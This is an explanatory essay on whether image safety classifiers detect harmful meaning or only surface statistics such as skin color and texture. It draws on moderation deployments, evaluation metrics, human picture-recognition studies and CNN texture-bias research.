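# Do image safety classifiers recognize harmful meaning or the surface statistics of photographs?

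## What is an image safety classifier, and what would show that it recognizes meaning?

An image safety classifier is a program that labels an image as safe or unsafe, often with a score and a category such as nudity, violence or hate. The label depends on a policy that states what a platform or developer forbids. Social networks run these classifiers on the pictures that users post. Makers of image generators run them on the output before showing it to anyone, and people who assemble training data for other models run them on collections too large to check by hand.

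Researchers disagree about what such a program responds to. A person recognizes the same stabbing in a photograph, an oil painting and a rough sketch. A classifier receives only pixel values, and training may have tied its verdict to surface statistics, which are local regularities of color, texture and fine detail that can be measured without knowing what the picture depicts. Or its verdict may depend on harmful meaning, which is anything a picture depicts or conveys, in any medium, that the policy counts as harmful. A classifier of either kind can give the same answers on ordinary photographs, so a high score on photographs does not show which kind it is.

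### Where the classifiers are in use

The social network Bluesky is unusually open about how it moderates content. As Majumdar, Paul and colleagues describe in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Bluesky sends posted images to Hive, a commercial classifier that scores each one for 128 classes of content, and fixed rules turn those scores into labels such as "nudity" or "graphic-media". Human moderators assign the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats.

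Larger platforms disclose less. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites a June Axios report in which Meta said AI did 50 percent of its content review and that it expected the share to grow by the end of the year. By November, Meta employees were telling the *Guardian* that the systems miss nuance and take down posts they should leave up. Meta replied that its systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people in its latest tests, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Neither figure separates still images from text and video.

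*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) lists uses of these classifiers outside social networks. LAION, an organization that publishes training data, ran two classifiers over its collections, the larger of which holds 5.85 billion image-text pairs. The image generator Stable Diffusion has a built-in safety filter. Researchers also use classifiers to count how many unsafe images a generator produces before and after a safety fix. Classifier misses do more harm in this last use, because a generator will look safe if its unsafe images are of a kind the classifier misses.

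### Counting skin pixels

The plainest example of a surface statistic comes from *Finding Naked People* (Fleck, Forsyth and Bregler, 1996), which detected skin by its color and texture. Blood gives skin red and melanin gives it yellow and brown, so its hues fall in a narrow band, which shifts toward yellow as the color gets more saturated. Skin also has little texture. For every pixel, the program computed hue, saturation and local variation in brightness, and marked the pixel as skin if all three were in range. It then enlarged the marked regions slightly to include highlights, and compared their share of the picture with a threshold of 30 percent.

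Nothing in this rule refers to a body. Fleck and Forsyth, in *Naked People Skin Filter*, point out that faces pass the color and texture tests and go unflagged only because they cover too little of the image. The filter therefore flags close-up portraits, and it also flagged wood and animal fur.

A person in a bikini triggers the detector for the same reason. The fabric covers only a small part of the skin-colored area, so if the person fills the frame, the share of skin-colored pixels is still above the threshold. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, describe this as a known failure of skin-ratio detectors and add that it affects people with larger bodies most. The detector makes the opposite error with pencil drawings. Graphite on white paper has no pixels in the skin band, so the drawing passes whatever it depicts.

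Still, the filter worked fairly well on the kind of pictures it was designed for. It caught 119 of 138 photographs of naked people and wrongly flagged 104 of 1,401 control images. A web page by Fleck and Forsyth, also called *Finding Naked People*, reports that on a larger collection the filter caught 448 of 565 nudes and wrongly flagged 485 of 4,289 controls. Its rule included no concept of a person, yet it caught about four in five of these nudes. Modern classifiers score better on photographs, but such a score is still compatible with a rule that would be useless on a drawing.

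### One photograph, three designs

Take a photograph from a beach. A lifeguard kneels over an unconscious woman in a bikini and presses on her chest with both hands.

NudeNet, a free nudity detector, is an example of a network trained from scratch on labeled images. Layers of small filters slide over the pixel grid of the beach picture, and each filter multiplies a patch of values by its weights and adds up the products. Filters near the input give high values for edges and patches of color, later ones combine these into larger patterns, and the last layer turns the result into a score for "explicit". The weights all come from training, in which the network scores each labeled image and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly to shrink the gap between score and label. According to Qu and colleagues, NudeNet learned from about 160,000 images labeled by software rather than people. They class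 the collection as real-world imagery, although it also has categories for drawings and for hentai, Japanese pornographic cartoons. The training procedure doesn't favor bodies over skin tones, because any pattern that separates explicit images from the others lowers the error, and skin tone separates them quite well in photographs.

The second design puts a small classifier on top of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that images it treats as similar lie close together. LAION's *CLIP based NSFW Detector* (2022) takes only that list as input ("NSFW" means "not safe for work"). NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier* page still documents the same approach for filtering datasets. The beach photograph becomes 768 numbers. In NVIDIA's code (*nemo_curator.models.nsfw*), the classifier maps these to 64 numbers,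 then 512, then 256, and finally to a single score between 0 (safe) and 1 (not safe).

The classifier is tiny, with roughly 214,000 adjustable weights, and it receives only CLIP's embedding of an image, not the pixels. If CLIP gives the rescue and a very different scene nearly the same embedding, the classifier will give them nearly the same score. It will also tolerate some differences in style without having to learn to, if CLIP places a painting of a scene near a photograph of it. Stable Diffusion's filter uses CLIP differently. It measures how close an image's embedding is to the embeddings of 20 sensitive terms, including "nude" and "sex".

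A vision-language model (VLM) takes the safety policy as input along with the image. In *LlavaGuard* (2024), by Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, the policy lists nine categories and states what images should not contain and what they can contain in each. An image encoder converts the photograph into vectors, and a language model processes these together with the policy text to produce a short answer with a rating, a category and a rationale. For the beach picture, a good answer would be "safe" with a sentence about resuscitation. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), by Singh, Doshi and colleagues, presents a VLM from NVIDIA with 4 billion parameters. This model returns only a label when speed matters and adds its reasoning on request.

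A sensible rationale doesn't prove that the model understood the picture. Helff and colleagues generated their training rationales by machine, from prompts that already contained the correct rating and category, so the model learned to produce similar text along with its ratings. VLMs also depend on their image encoders. LLaVA, one of the VLMs that Qu and colleagues tested, uses CLIP's. Photographs still dominate the safety training, too. In Nemotron's human-annotated image data, 99 percent of the pictures are real photographs or text on a plain background.

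### Four levels at which a classifier can be right

"Recognizing" the beach scene can mean several things, and arguments about classifiers often slide between them.

At the level of pixel statistics, the picture contains a large area of smooth, warm color. A skin counter stops there.

At the level of object shape, the image contains two human bodies, one bent over the other. Fleck and colleagues' system had a second stage that looked for shapes within the skin-colored regions. It found long strips with nearly parallel edges, joined them into limbs, and joined limbs into hips or into a trunk with thighs, rejecting arrangements impossible for a human skeleton. This stage cut false alarms from 104 to 48, though rows of parallel edges in industrial scenes often fooled it. It also cut correct detections from 119 to 72, because many photographs show no clear limbs.

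The depicted event is who does what to whom. A rescue and an assault can put two bodies in almost the same position, but they differ in where the hands are and which person needs help. A classifier that recognizes the shapes but not the roles will classify both pictures the same way.

The last kind of meaning is meaning under a policy. A distressing photograph of first aid is unsafe under a policy that forbids all distressing medical scenes, but safe under one that makes an exception for first aid. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) gives the example of a policy that allows sexual content, and so permits an image that other policies would block. The bikini picture, too, is an error only under some policies, because Fleck and Forsyth described the people they wanted to find as "naked or scantily-dressed", and by that description the filter was right. Some meanings also don't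 correspond to any object in the image. In *SingGuard* (2026), hateful memes were the hardest kind of image for every model tested, because the hate comes from the combination of a caption, a picture and knowledge about the group it targets.

A policy's rules can also depend on the medium. Bluesky has a separate label for sexually suggestive cartoons. Riccio and colleagues count artistic nudity as safe, whereas Qu and colleagues judge content regardless of its form. So turning a photograph into a painting can change its status. This usually won't happen with an image of a stabbing, but it may with a nude, depending on the policy.

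### Precision, recall and F1

Most studies report precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of flagged images that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful images that the classifier flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

Suppose a test set has 100 harmful and 100 harmless photographs, and a classifier flags 90 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones. Someone then paints all 200 scenes, and the classifier flags 60 of the harmful paintings and 10 of the harmless ones. The last row of the table shows a classifier that flags everything.

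| Case | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Paintings | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Flags everything | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The drop in F1 from 0.90 to 0.71 comes almost entirely from lower recall. When this classifier flags a painting, it is still usually right, but it misses 40 harmful paintings, compared with 10 harmful photographs. F1 alone can be misleading. On a balanced test set, a program that flags every image scores 0.67 (bottom row), only slightly below the classifier's score on paintings.

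F1 also depends on how common harmful images are in the test. Majumdar and colleagues found that 2.7 percent of randomly chosen Bluesky posts were unsafe. On 1,000 such posts, 27 of them harmful, the classifier from the first row would catch about 24 and raise about 97 false alarms. Its precision would drop to 0.20 and its F1 to 0.33, though the classifier has not changed. Comparing F1 on photographs with F1 on paintings therefore makes sense only if both sets have the same proportion of harmful images.

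Bluesky's own system favors precision over recall. On those random posts, which contain text as well as images, Majumdar and colleagues found that everything it flagged was unsafe (a precision of 1.00), but it missed nearly nine in ten unsafe posts (a recall of 0.12). Its F1 was 0.22. Google's Gemini 3.5, given the written policy, had a precision of 0.55, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.60.

### Two tests, and why it takes both

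A test for meaning has to change the surface and the meaning separately.

An invariance test checks that the verdict stays the same when an image changes but its meaning under the policy does not. The lifeguard, for example, should get the same verdict when he is painted, sketched or somewhat blurred. Qu and colleagues ran essentially this test. They took 40 unsafe photographs that three classifiers had handled correctly, made oil-painting and grid versions of each, and checked by hand whether the content had survived. Only 17 originals, with 153 variants, remained. Software that changes a picture's style readily changes what it depicts as well, and without the human check, a classifier's response to changed content would be counted as an error. Correct verdicts generally became rarer as the changes got stronger.

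The invariance test should also compare verdicts image by image, because verdicts can flip without changing the totals. In the painting example, there are 10 false alarms both times, but if they are for 10 different scenes, 20 verdicts on harmless scenes have flipped.

A classifier that flags every image, or none, passes every invariance test, so we also need a sensitivity test, which checks that the verdict changes when a small edit changes the image's meaning under the policy. The test uses a counterfactual pair, two nearly identical images that differ only in what makes one of them unsafe. For example, moving a lifeguard's hands from a woman's breastbone to her throat turns a rescue into a strangling but changes very few pixels.

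Sensitivity alone also proves little. A classifier so unstable that any edit flips its verdict would separate every pair. A classifier that only measures bare skin would separate a pair showing the same sunbather in a wetsuit and naked, because that edit changes the amount of skin along with the meaning. The test therefore needs pairs that can't be told apart by surface statistics.

The two tests are most informative when applied to the same scenes. With a photograph and a drawing of both the rescue and the strangling, a classifier that recognizes meaning should label both images of the strangling unsafe and both images of the rescue safe. A classifier that flags everything gets the rescues wrong. One that reacts to photographic texture treats the drawings differently from the photographs, and one that only detects two entangled bodies cannot separate the rescue from the strangling in either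 medium. Four correct labels could be luck, but correct labels across hundreds of scenes and several ways of depicting them would be hard to explain by surface statistics.

### How far people agree on the labels

All of these measurements compare a classifier's verdict with a label, and the people who assign labels disagree. For *UnsafeBench*, three of the researchers sorted 12,932 images into safe, unsafe and not classifiable. Two of them labeled each image, and the third resolved disagreements. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.47, which is usually described as moderate agreement. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the maximum possible, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. If people would agree on half of the images by chance, a kappa of 0.47 corresponds to agreement on about 74 percent.

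Clearer rules seem to help annotators agree. The annotators in the Bluesky study first labeled 100 trial posts, discussed every disagreement and wrote a codebook with explicit rules for cases such as artistic nudity. They then reached 0.813 on a related measure, Cohen's kappa. This figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier one, because the posts, categories and statistic all differ. A codebook also doesn't resolve every disagreement. When two of the same researchers judged which of two VLMs had made the better decision on posts where the models disagreed, their kappa was 0.27. Singh and colleagues note that annotators' cultural background, their reading of the policy and fatigue can all affect such labels.

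This limits what a single score can show. If 10 of the 100 "harmful" labels in the example above were wrong, and 10 of the 100 "harmless" ones, a flawless classifier would flag 90 of the images labeled harmful and 10 of those labeled harmless. It would score 0.90, the same as the imperfect classifier in the table. Differences in score between two sets of images are safer to interpret, provided that the labels are about equally reliable in both. In *UnsafeBench* they nearly were, with a kappa of 0.49 for images from the web and 0.46 for AI-generated ones. *UnsafeBench* also excluded 29 percent of the generated images as unclassifiable, against 13 percent of the web images, so the generated images that remained in the test were the more legible ones. If classifiers do worse on those, unreliable labels are unlikely to be the main reason.

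## How much of a picture do people need to recognize what it shows?

An invariance test is valid only if people still recognize a scene after it has been repainted or sketched, because otherwise a classifier's failure to recognize it wouldn't be a flaw. Psychologists have studied how people recognize pictures with reduced detail for more than sixty years, but mostly with everyday objects, faces and landscapes, so applying their results to violence or nudity is an extrapolation.

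### A boy raised without picture books

Hochberg and Brooks (1962), in *Pictorial Recognition as an Unlearned Ability*, tested on one child whether seeing a dog in a few pen strokes is a learned skill, like reading the word "dog". His parents taught him words using only toys and other solid objects, kept pictures out of his way and never named one in his hearing. He still saw some pictures, including a Japanese print on a wall at home, billboards along highways and a decal of babies on his high chair. At 19 months he saw a horse on a television in the next room and shouted "dog". Around the same time he pointed at the decal and said "baby". His parents could not have ignored such remarks for much longer, so the researchers began testing.

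They handed him 21 cards with pictures of objects such as a car, a shoe, a doll and a key. With one exception, he saw the line drawing of an object before any photograph of it, so he couldn't learn from the photograph what the drawing showed. Parents may hear the right word in unclear speech, so two judges who had not been in the room scored the tapes. The judges first listened to the boy naming real objects, to get used to his pronunciation. Then they tried to work out from his words alone which of eight objects he had been looking at. They got far more of the line drawings right than guessing would explain (p < 0.01).

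This evidence comes from a single child, who had seen some pictures. But he recognized outline drawings even though nobody had told him that a picture stands for a thing. *Why Do Line Drawings Work?* (Hertzmann, 2020) cites similar evidence from infants, members of tribal societies and chimpanzees.

In *Pictorial Perception and Culture*, however, Deregowski (1972) concluded from experiments in Africa that people of different cultures perceive the same picture differently, and that perceiving pictures takes some form of learning. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. Hochberg and Brooks point out that an earlier African study, by Hudson, tested whether viewers understood where things in a picture were in space, which is different from recognizing them. Perhaps people need some experience with pictures to judge whether a drawn knife touches the man beside it, but don't need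 to be taught to recognize the knife.

### Naming objects from a few lines

Adults who have seen pictures all their lives recognize simple drawings about as fast as photographs. Biederman and Ju (1988) showed people common objects for 50 to 100 milliseconds, either in professional color photographs or in simplified drawings of the objects' main parts. In three experiments people named the object, and in a fourth they said whether it matched a given name. According to Biederman (1987), who described the results ahead of publication, people responded to the photographs 11 milliseconds faster, but their error rate was 3.9 percent higher. He considered overall performance on the two kinds of picture equivalent.

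The experiments also tested whether color helps people recognize objects that have a typical color. If it did, photographs should have helped more with bananas, which are usually yellow, than with chairs, which can be any color, but they did not. Biederman concluded that people first identify an object by the edges of its parts, even though they see its color and texture at the same time. He limited this claim to pictures with high-contrast edges. Color and texture may well help where edges are hard to make out. The style of a drawing matters too. *Effect of surface characteristics and style of production on naming and verification* found that line width, exposure and contrast all changed how quickly people named drawings.

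People can also recognize an object when much of the drawing is missing. Biederman's group showed people drawings of objects that need six or nine parts to look complete, such as an airplane, but included only three or four of the parts and displayed each drawing for a tenth of a second. People still named almost 90 percent of the objects correctly.

Recognition depends heavily on which lines are missing. If someone erases a stretch in the middle of a smooth curve in a drawing of a cup, viewers fill the gap by continuing the curve. If they erase the same amount of line where the handle meets the body, and the loose ends happen to line up, viewers join the handle and the rim into one false curve and no longer see the parts of the cup. In experiments by Biederman and Blickle, the median error rate for drawings with this second kind of gap was 100 percent. Looking for five seconds didn't help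 with most of them, and even people who had seen the intact drawings beforehand got more than 60 percent wrong. When the gaps fell in the middle of curves, people named the objects accurately if they had enough time, but they got 65 percent wrong when they had only a tenth of a second.

So the share of lines or pixels that survives is a poor measure of how recognizable a picture is. Two sketches of the same stabbing can have equal amounts of ink, but the knife may be recognizable in only one. This is a practical reason to have people check the altered images in an invariance test, as Qu and colleagues did.

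### Whole scenes

People can quickly categorize drawings of whole scenes as well as drawings of single objects. Walther, Chai and colleagues (2011) studied this with brain scans in *Simple line drawings suffice for functional MRI decoding of natural scene categories*. Ten people looked at photographs of beaches, city streets, forests, highways, mountains and offices, and at line drawings that artists had traced from those photographs. For each person, a program learned which patterns of brain activity went with each category from all but one of the scanning runs, then guessed the categories in the remaining run. Random guessing would be right about 17 percent of the time.

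The table lists brain areas roughly from early to late stages of visual processing. Its last column shows how closely the program's mistakes for photographs correlate with its mistakes for drawings. A high correlation means the program confused the same pairs of categories, such as beaches and highways, whether people were looking at photographs or drawings.

| Brain area | Correct, photographs | Correct, drawings | Correlation of errors |
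|---|---|---|---|
| Primary visual cortex (V1) | 24% | 29% | 0.47 |
| V2 and VP | 27% | 27% | 0.47 |
| V4 | 24% | 26% | 0.52 |
| Parahippocampal place area | 32% | 29% | 0.86 |
| Retrosplenial cortex | 23% | 23% | 0.76 |

The program did not do significantly better with photographs than with drawings in any area. The correlations in the top two rows were not statistically significant, but those for the two scene-processing areas at the bottom were high. This fits the idea that the brain responds differently to the two kinds of picture at first and more similarly later. However, the numbers are not far above chance, and a study of ten people could have missed modest differences. In *Distinguishing the roles of edge, color, and other surface information*, Yao, Fu and colleagues (2025) used electrical recordings from the scalp to study a coarser distinction, whether a scene is natural or not.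 They found that edge information was more effective for this distinction in line drawings than in color photographs.

Walther and colleagues also erased parts of the drawings. Thirteen people saw three drawings in a row, for an average of 175 milliseconds each, and said whether the middle one belonged to the same category as the other two. They still did better than chance when 75 percent of the middle drawing's pixels were missing. At that level, they did worse without the long lines than without the short ones. Long lines tend to separate large areas such as sky and water, while short ones mark details such as leaves and windows.

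The artists who made these drawings chose which parts of each photograph mattered, an advantage that a computer-made sketch may lack. *Neural correlates of local parallelism during naturalistic vision* reproduces their instructions, which were to trace the important lines so that "a human observer can recognize the scene and salient objects". The results therefore show how well people recognize scenes from good drawings. Sketches made by software that traces every strong edge can be much harder to recognize.

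### Who is doing what to whom

To tell an assault from a rescue, viewers need to know who is acting (the agent) and who is being acted upon (the patient). Hafri, Papafragou and Trueswell (2013) showed people photographs of events, such as a girl pushing a boy, for either 37 or 73 milliseconds, then asked questions such as whether the boy was performing the action. People answered better than chance even at 37 milliseconds, much shorter than a blink, according to *Thematic roles*. They could also recognize the type of event at that speed, according to *The Agent Preference in Visual Event Apprehension*. The photographs included punching and kicking as well as feeding and brushing, so some of this evidence concerns violence, though only staged violence.

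However, doing better than chance is a weak standard, and people may have met it in more than one way. *Thematic roles* notes that someone could answer correctly by recognizing a pusher and a person being pushed, without a general idea of agents and patients. Posture could also be enough, because a person who is kicking usually has a leg in the air. But posture would hardly distinguish the lifeguard's rescue from the strangling.

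These were also color photographs, and events may be harder to recognize in drawings. When Dobel and colleagues (2007) showed line drawings of complex scenes for 100 milliseconds, people identified the action correctly on only 19 percent of trials. At 300 milliseconds, they did so on only 46 percent. The two studies used different scenes and asked different questions, so the difference in their results may have little to do with the use of drawings. A direct test would show the same assaults and rescues as both photographs and drawings.

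A content moderator can look at an image for longer than a third of a second. People can also recognize an action from very little if they see the right fragment. In *Primed for Action*, Rybansky, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) cut videos of kitchen activities down to the smallest pieces that viewers could still recognize, and report that people need only minimal visual information to name the action.

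### Exaggerated faces

A caricature changes the shape of a face on purpose, and people who know the face may recognize it faster as a result. Rhodes, Brennan and Carey (1987), in *Identification and Ratings of Caricatures*, used a program that Brennan had written to exaggerate faces by measured amounts. It works in three steps. First, an operator traces a photograph with 37 lines running through 169 points. Next, the program scales the drawing so that its pupils line up with those of an average face, and computes how far each point lies from the matching point on the average face. Finally, it increases all these differences by the same percentage. For any one measurement,

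new value = original value + exaggeration × (original value − average value)

Suppose that, after scaling, the average jaw is 120 units wide and a man's jaw is 132. An exaggeration of 50 percent adds half of the 12-unit difference, making his jaw 138 units wide. If his nose is 49 units long and the average is 50, the same exaggeration shortens it only to 48.5, so his wide jaw becomes much more noticeable while his nose still looks ordinary. An exaggeration of minus 50 percent narrows his jaw to 126 units and lengthens his nose to 49.5. The researchers call the resulting blander face an anticaricature.

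Twenty graduate students tried to identify drawings of people from their own department. They took 3.2 seconds on average to recognize a 50 percent caricature, 6.4 seconds for an accurate drawing and 12.3 seconds for an anticaricature. The caricature and the anticaricature are equally far from the accurate drawing, and in the example both change the jaw by 6 units. How hard a picture is to recognize therefore depends on the direction of the change as well as its size.

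*Coding spatial variations in faces and simple shapes* compares two possible reasons why caricatures can help people recognize faces. People may remember each face by how it differs from an average face, in which case a caricature exaggerates the differences they have stored. Or they may store each face's own measurements without reference to an average. A caricature could still help then, because it makes the face less like the many ordinary faces that people might confuse it with.

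Students recognized the caricatures faster but not significantly more accurately, identifying 33 percent of them, compared with 38 percent of the accurate drawings and 27 percent of the anticaricatures. The best amount of exaggeration varies between studies. Rhodes and colleagues estimated that their students would have judged a drawing exaggerated by about 16 percent to be the best likeness. Benson and Perrett (1991), in *Perception and recognition of photographic quality facial caricatures*, found that only 4.4 percent was best for photographs of famous people. Rhodes (1993), in *When Do Caricatures Look Good*, then found a best value of 5.5 percent for line drawings of famous people, which suggests that the choice of faces explains more of the difference than the medium does.

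People who didn't know the faces showed no such preference. When Rhodes and colleagues asked twenty other students to compare drawings of strangers with photographs of the same people, the students rated the accurate drawing the best likeness and a 25 percent caricature the worst. But a little study of a face may be enough to make a caricature useful for recognizing it. In *Facial Distinctiveness and the Power of Caricatures*, people who had learned strangers' names from photographs recognized caricatures at least as accurately as undistorted images.

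### Why lines work at all

Real objects rarely have black outlines, so it is not obvious why people recognize objects in outline drawings. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1968 that pictures are a system of symbols, like written language, which people presumably learn from their culture. The case of the boy without picture books is hard to reconcile with this view, at least for simple outlines.

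A more popular explanation is that lines stand for edges. The visual cortex has cells that respond to edges, meaning places where brightness changes abruptly. Sayim and Cavanagh proposed in 2011 that a line in the right place activates the same cells as the edge of a real object would. Hertzmann (2021), in *The Role of Edges in Line Drawing Perception*, raises four objections to this:

- Software that marks every edge in a photograph also marks shadows and textures, which artists leave out, and the result often doesn't look like a drawing.
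- People see more than edges. They can easily tell a thin black line from the border of a dark shape, although both would count as an edge.
- The theory gives no reason why a visual system should ignore everything else in the picture.
- It doesn't cover mosaics, stippling or Impressionist paintings, whose edges don't match those of the real scene, but which people understand anyway.

Hertzmann's own proposal, the realism hypothesis, is that people see a line drawing as if it were a realistic image of an unusually lit scene. An example is a room where everything is painted matte white and the only light is a lamp on the viewer's forehead. The brightness of each surface then equals the cosine of the angle between the direction it faces and the direction to the viewer's eye. A surface that faces the viewer has brightness 1 and looks white. One tilted by 60 degrees has brightness 0.5. Where a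 surface curves out of sight, the angle reaches 90 degrees and the brightness falls to 0. A ball in this room is white in the middle and has a thin black rim, so it resembles a drawing of a circle. Tracing the darkest parts of such an image with a pen gives a good line drawing of most smooth shapes. On this view, people understand drawings because they can already make sense of unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar light.

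One result seems to favor edges. When Cole and colleagues asked artists to draw three-dimensional models, methods based on edges best predicted where the artists put their lines. Hertzmann replies that where people draw lines is a separate question from why viewers understand them. An artist may add a line to a nose that has no dark crease because the nose would look flat without it. His reply is reasonable, but the direct evidence for his hypothesis is also thin. In an informal trial, he gave line drawings to a program that had learned to estimate depth from photographs and film alone. Its estimates were plausible for some drawings, especially street scenes, but often bad for others.

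The disagreement matters for classifiers because Hertzmann means his hypothesis to apply to any system, including an artificial one, that understands real images. If he is right, a classifier that understands photographs of stabbings should also recognize a stabbing in a plain drawing, and a failure would be evidence that it never understood the photographs. If Goodman were right, the failure might only mean that the classifier hadn't learned how drawings work.

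### Where outlines are not enough

Faces are the clearest case of drawings working badly. In the caricature study, students identified only about a third of the drawings carefully traced from photographs, even though they knew the people shown. The drawings had no shading, hair color or texture. Once students learned who a drawing showed, they almost always saw the resemblance. One student, an amateur artist who often drew faces, identified every caricature and 83 percent of the accurate drawings, so practice may help. People can tell that an outline shows a face far more reliably than they can tell whose face it is. This matters for a policy that forbids sexual images of real people, because viewers of a line drawing may all see the nudity but disagree about whether it shows a particular person.

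Color and texture also matter when the harmful meaning depends on them. A dark puddle under a man in an ink drawing could be blood, oil or his shadow. Bruises and burns may vanish when an artist draws only outlines. Drawings that lose the harmful meaning in these ways don't belong in an invariance test.

Other meanings depend on knowledge that visual detail can't supply. Someone who has never heard of the Nazis can see a swastika clearly without recognizing it as a hate symbol, and someone who knows it only from Buddhist temples may take it for a religious sign. Hateful caricatures also depend on what the viewer knows. A caricature can still look like a particular politician because it exaggerates how that person's face differs from an average one, but this doesn't explain why drawing a whole group with the same grotesque nose is an insult. To recognize the insult, a viewer has to know the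 stereotype and whom it targets. Viewers who don't will miss the hate in a sharp color photograph of the caricature just as they would in a rough sketch.

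## Do image classifiers decide by texture or by shape?

Some results suggest that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) such as NudeNet, which slide filters across an image, rely on texture. CNNs could still classify images after researchers had scrambled the overall layout, but they did badly on sketches, even though people can name most common objects from an outline. For years, many researchers had assumed that CNNs also relied on shape, recognizing a car, for example, from the shapes of parts such as wheels and windows.

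If CNNs mostly use texture, a nudity or gore detector built the same way may recognize skin or blood without recognizing a body or a wound. But nearly all of the evidence comes from networks trained to classify everyday objects, so applying it to safety classifiers is an extrapolation.

### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first showed people and CNNs black silhouettes and edge drawings of objects, which show shape without texture. The CNNs recognized far fewer of them than people did. This result was hard to interpret because the CNNs had trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and CNNs tend to do badly on images unlike those they trained on. The researchers therefore built cue-conflict images, which look more like photographs but combine the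 shape of one object with the texture of another.

They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures. Some textures were fur or skin, while others were many copies of a man-made object, such as rows of bottles. They used only photographs that all four CNNs in the study had classified correctly.

The researchers then used style transfer to make 1,280 images, each merging an object with a texture. To merge a cat with elephant skin, for example, style transfer uses a trained CNN to detect features in a photograph of each. For the cat, it records which features appear at each place in the image. For the elephant skin, it records only which features tend to occur together, regardless of where. An algorithm then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its features match the cat's in position and the elephant skin's in how they occur together. The result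 has the outline and face of a cat, covered in wrinkled gray skin.

Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that interrupted further visual processing. They then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons for categories such as airplane, bottle, cat, elephant and knife. The researchers told them to choose what they saw and that there was no right or wrong answer. The CNNs classified the same images, and the researchers mapped the 1,000 ImageNet categories to the same 16, so "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

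ResNet-50, a widely used CNN with 50 layers, classified the original photograph of the cat as a tabby cat with 71.1 percent confidence. It classified the cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant with 63.9 percent confidence. Its next two guesses were an indri (a kind of lemur) and a black swan.

To summarize the answers, the researchers used a measure called shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

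Suppose a network classifies 1,000 cue-conflict images. It gives the shape's category for 300, the texture's category for 500, and some other category for 200. Its shape bias is 300 / (300 + 500) = 0.375. The 200 other answers don't count, so a much worse network with 30 shape answers, 50 texture answers and 920 others would also score 0.375.

Shape bias was 95.9 percent for people, 22.1 percent for ResNet-50, and between 17.2 and 42.9 percent for the other three CNNs.

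### How far small details can get a network

Earlier experiments had suggested that CNNs might do well on photographs without learning much about objects. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad and gradual to very fine. In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) removed some of these waves from two collections of small images, one of house numbers and one of common objects. They made two versions of each collection, one with only the coarser waves and one without a random tenth of all waves. The altered images looked worse, but Jo and Bengio judged that people could still easily recognize what they showed.

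CNNs trained on one version lost up to 28 percentage points of accuracy when tested on another. Increasing the number of layers from 92 to 200 made little difference. Training on all three versions closed the gap, but Jo and Bengio doubted that it taught the networks any concepts. They argued that training and test photographs share many superficial regularities, so a network that has learned only these can do well on both.

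Baker and colleagues proposed in 2018 that CNNs favor texture over shape, as Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues note in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021). The title of Baker's paper refers more narrowly to "global object shape", meaning an object's overall form rather than the form of its parts, a distinction that became important later.

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built BagNet, a modified ResNet-50 that cannot use overall shape. It classifies an image by the small features it contains, ignoring how they are arranged. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, each covering about 2 percent of a standard 224 × 224 input, its top five predictions included the correct ImageNet category for 87.6 percent of images. Even with patches of 9 × 9 pixels, a BagNet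 reached 70.0 percent in tests by Geirhos and colleagues.

BagNets show that a network can classify most ImageNet photographs without using overall shape, but they do not show that an ordinary ResNet-50 works this way. A safety classifier that worked like a BagNet could detect skin in the lifeguard photograph, but it could not distinguish hands on the woman's chest from hands on her throat unless a single patch showed both his hands and the part of her body they touched.

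### Training on repainted photographs

Networks may rely on texture because it is enough to classify ImageNet, so training does little to make them learn anything harder. Geirhos and colleagues tested this explanation by using style transfer to repaint every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, a lemur keeps its shape but may have the brushstrokes of a seascape, so texture no longer reveals the category. They used a different style-transfer method from the one behind the cue-conflict images, which made it less likely that the network would do well on the test merely because it had adapted to one method.

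An ordinary ResNet-50 had the correct category among its five best guesses for 16.4 percent of the stylized images, compared with 92.9 percent of ordinary photographs. After training on stylized images, it reached 79.0 percent on them and 82.6 percent on ordinary photographs, though starting from weights learned on ordinary ImageNet may have helped with the photographs. The BagNet with the smallest patches reached only 10.0 percent on stylized images even after training on them, so small details were no longer enough to classify the images.

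Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22 to 81 percent. A version trained on both stylized and ordinary images, then fine-tuned on ordinary ones, got 76.7 percent of ImageNet images right with its single best guess, compared with 76.1 percent for the original. It was also better at locating objects. The network trained only on stylized images handled most distortions better than the original, but not blur. Geirhos and colleagues attributed this robustness to the use of shape, since noise or snow changes an object's texture more than its shape.

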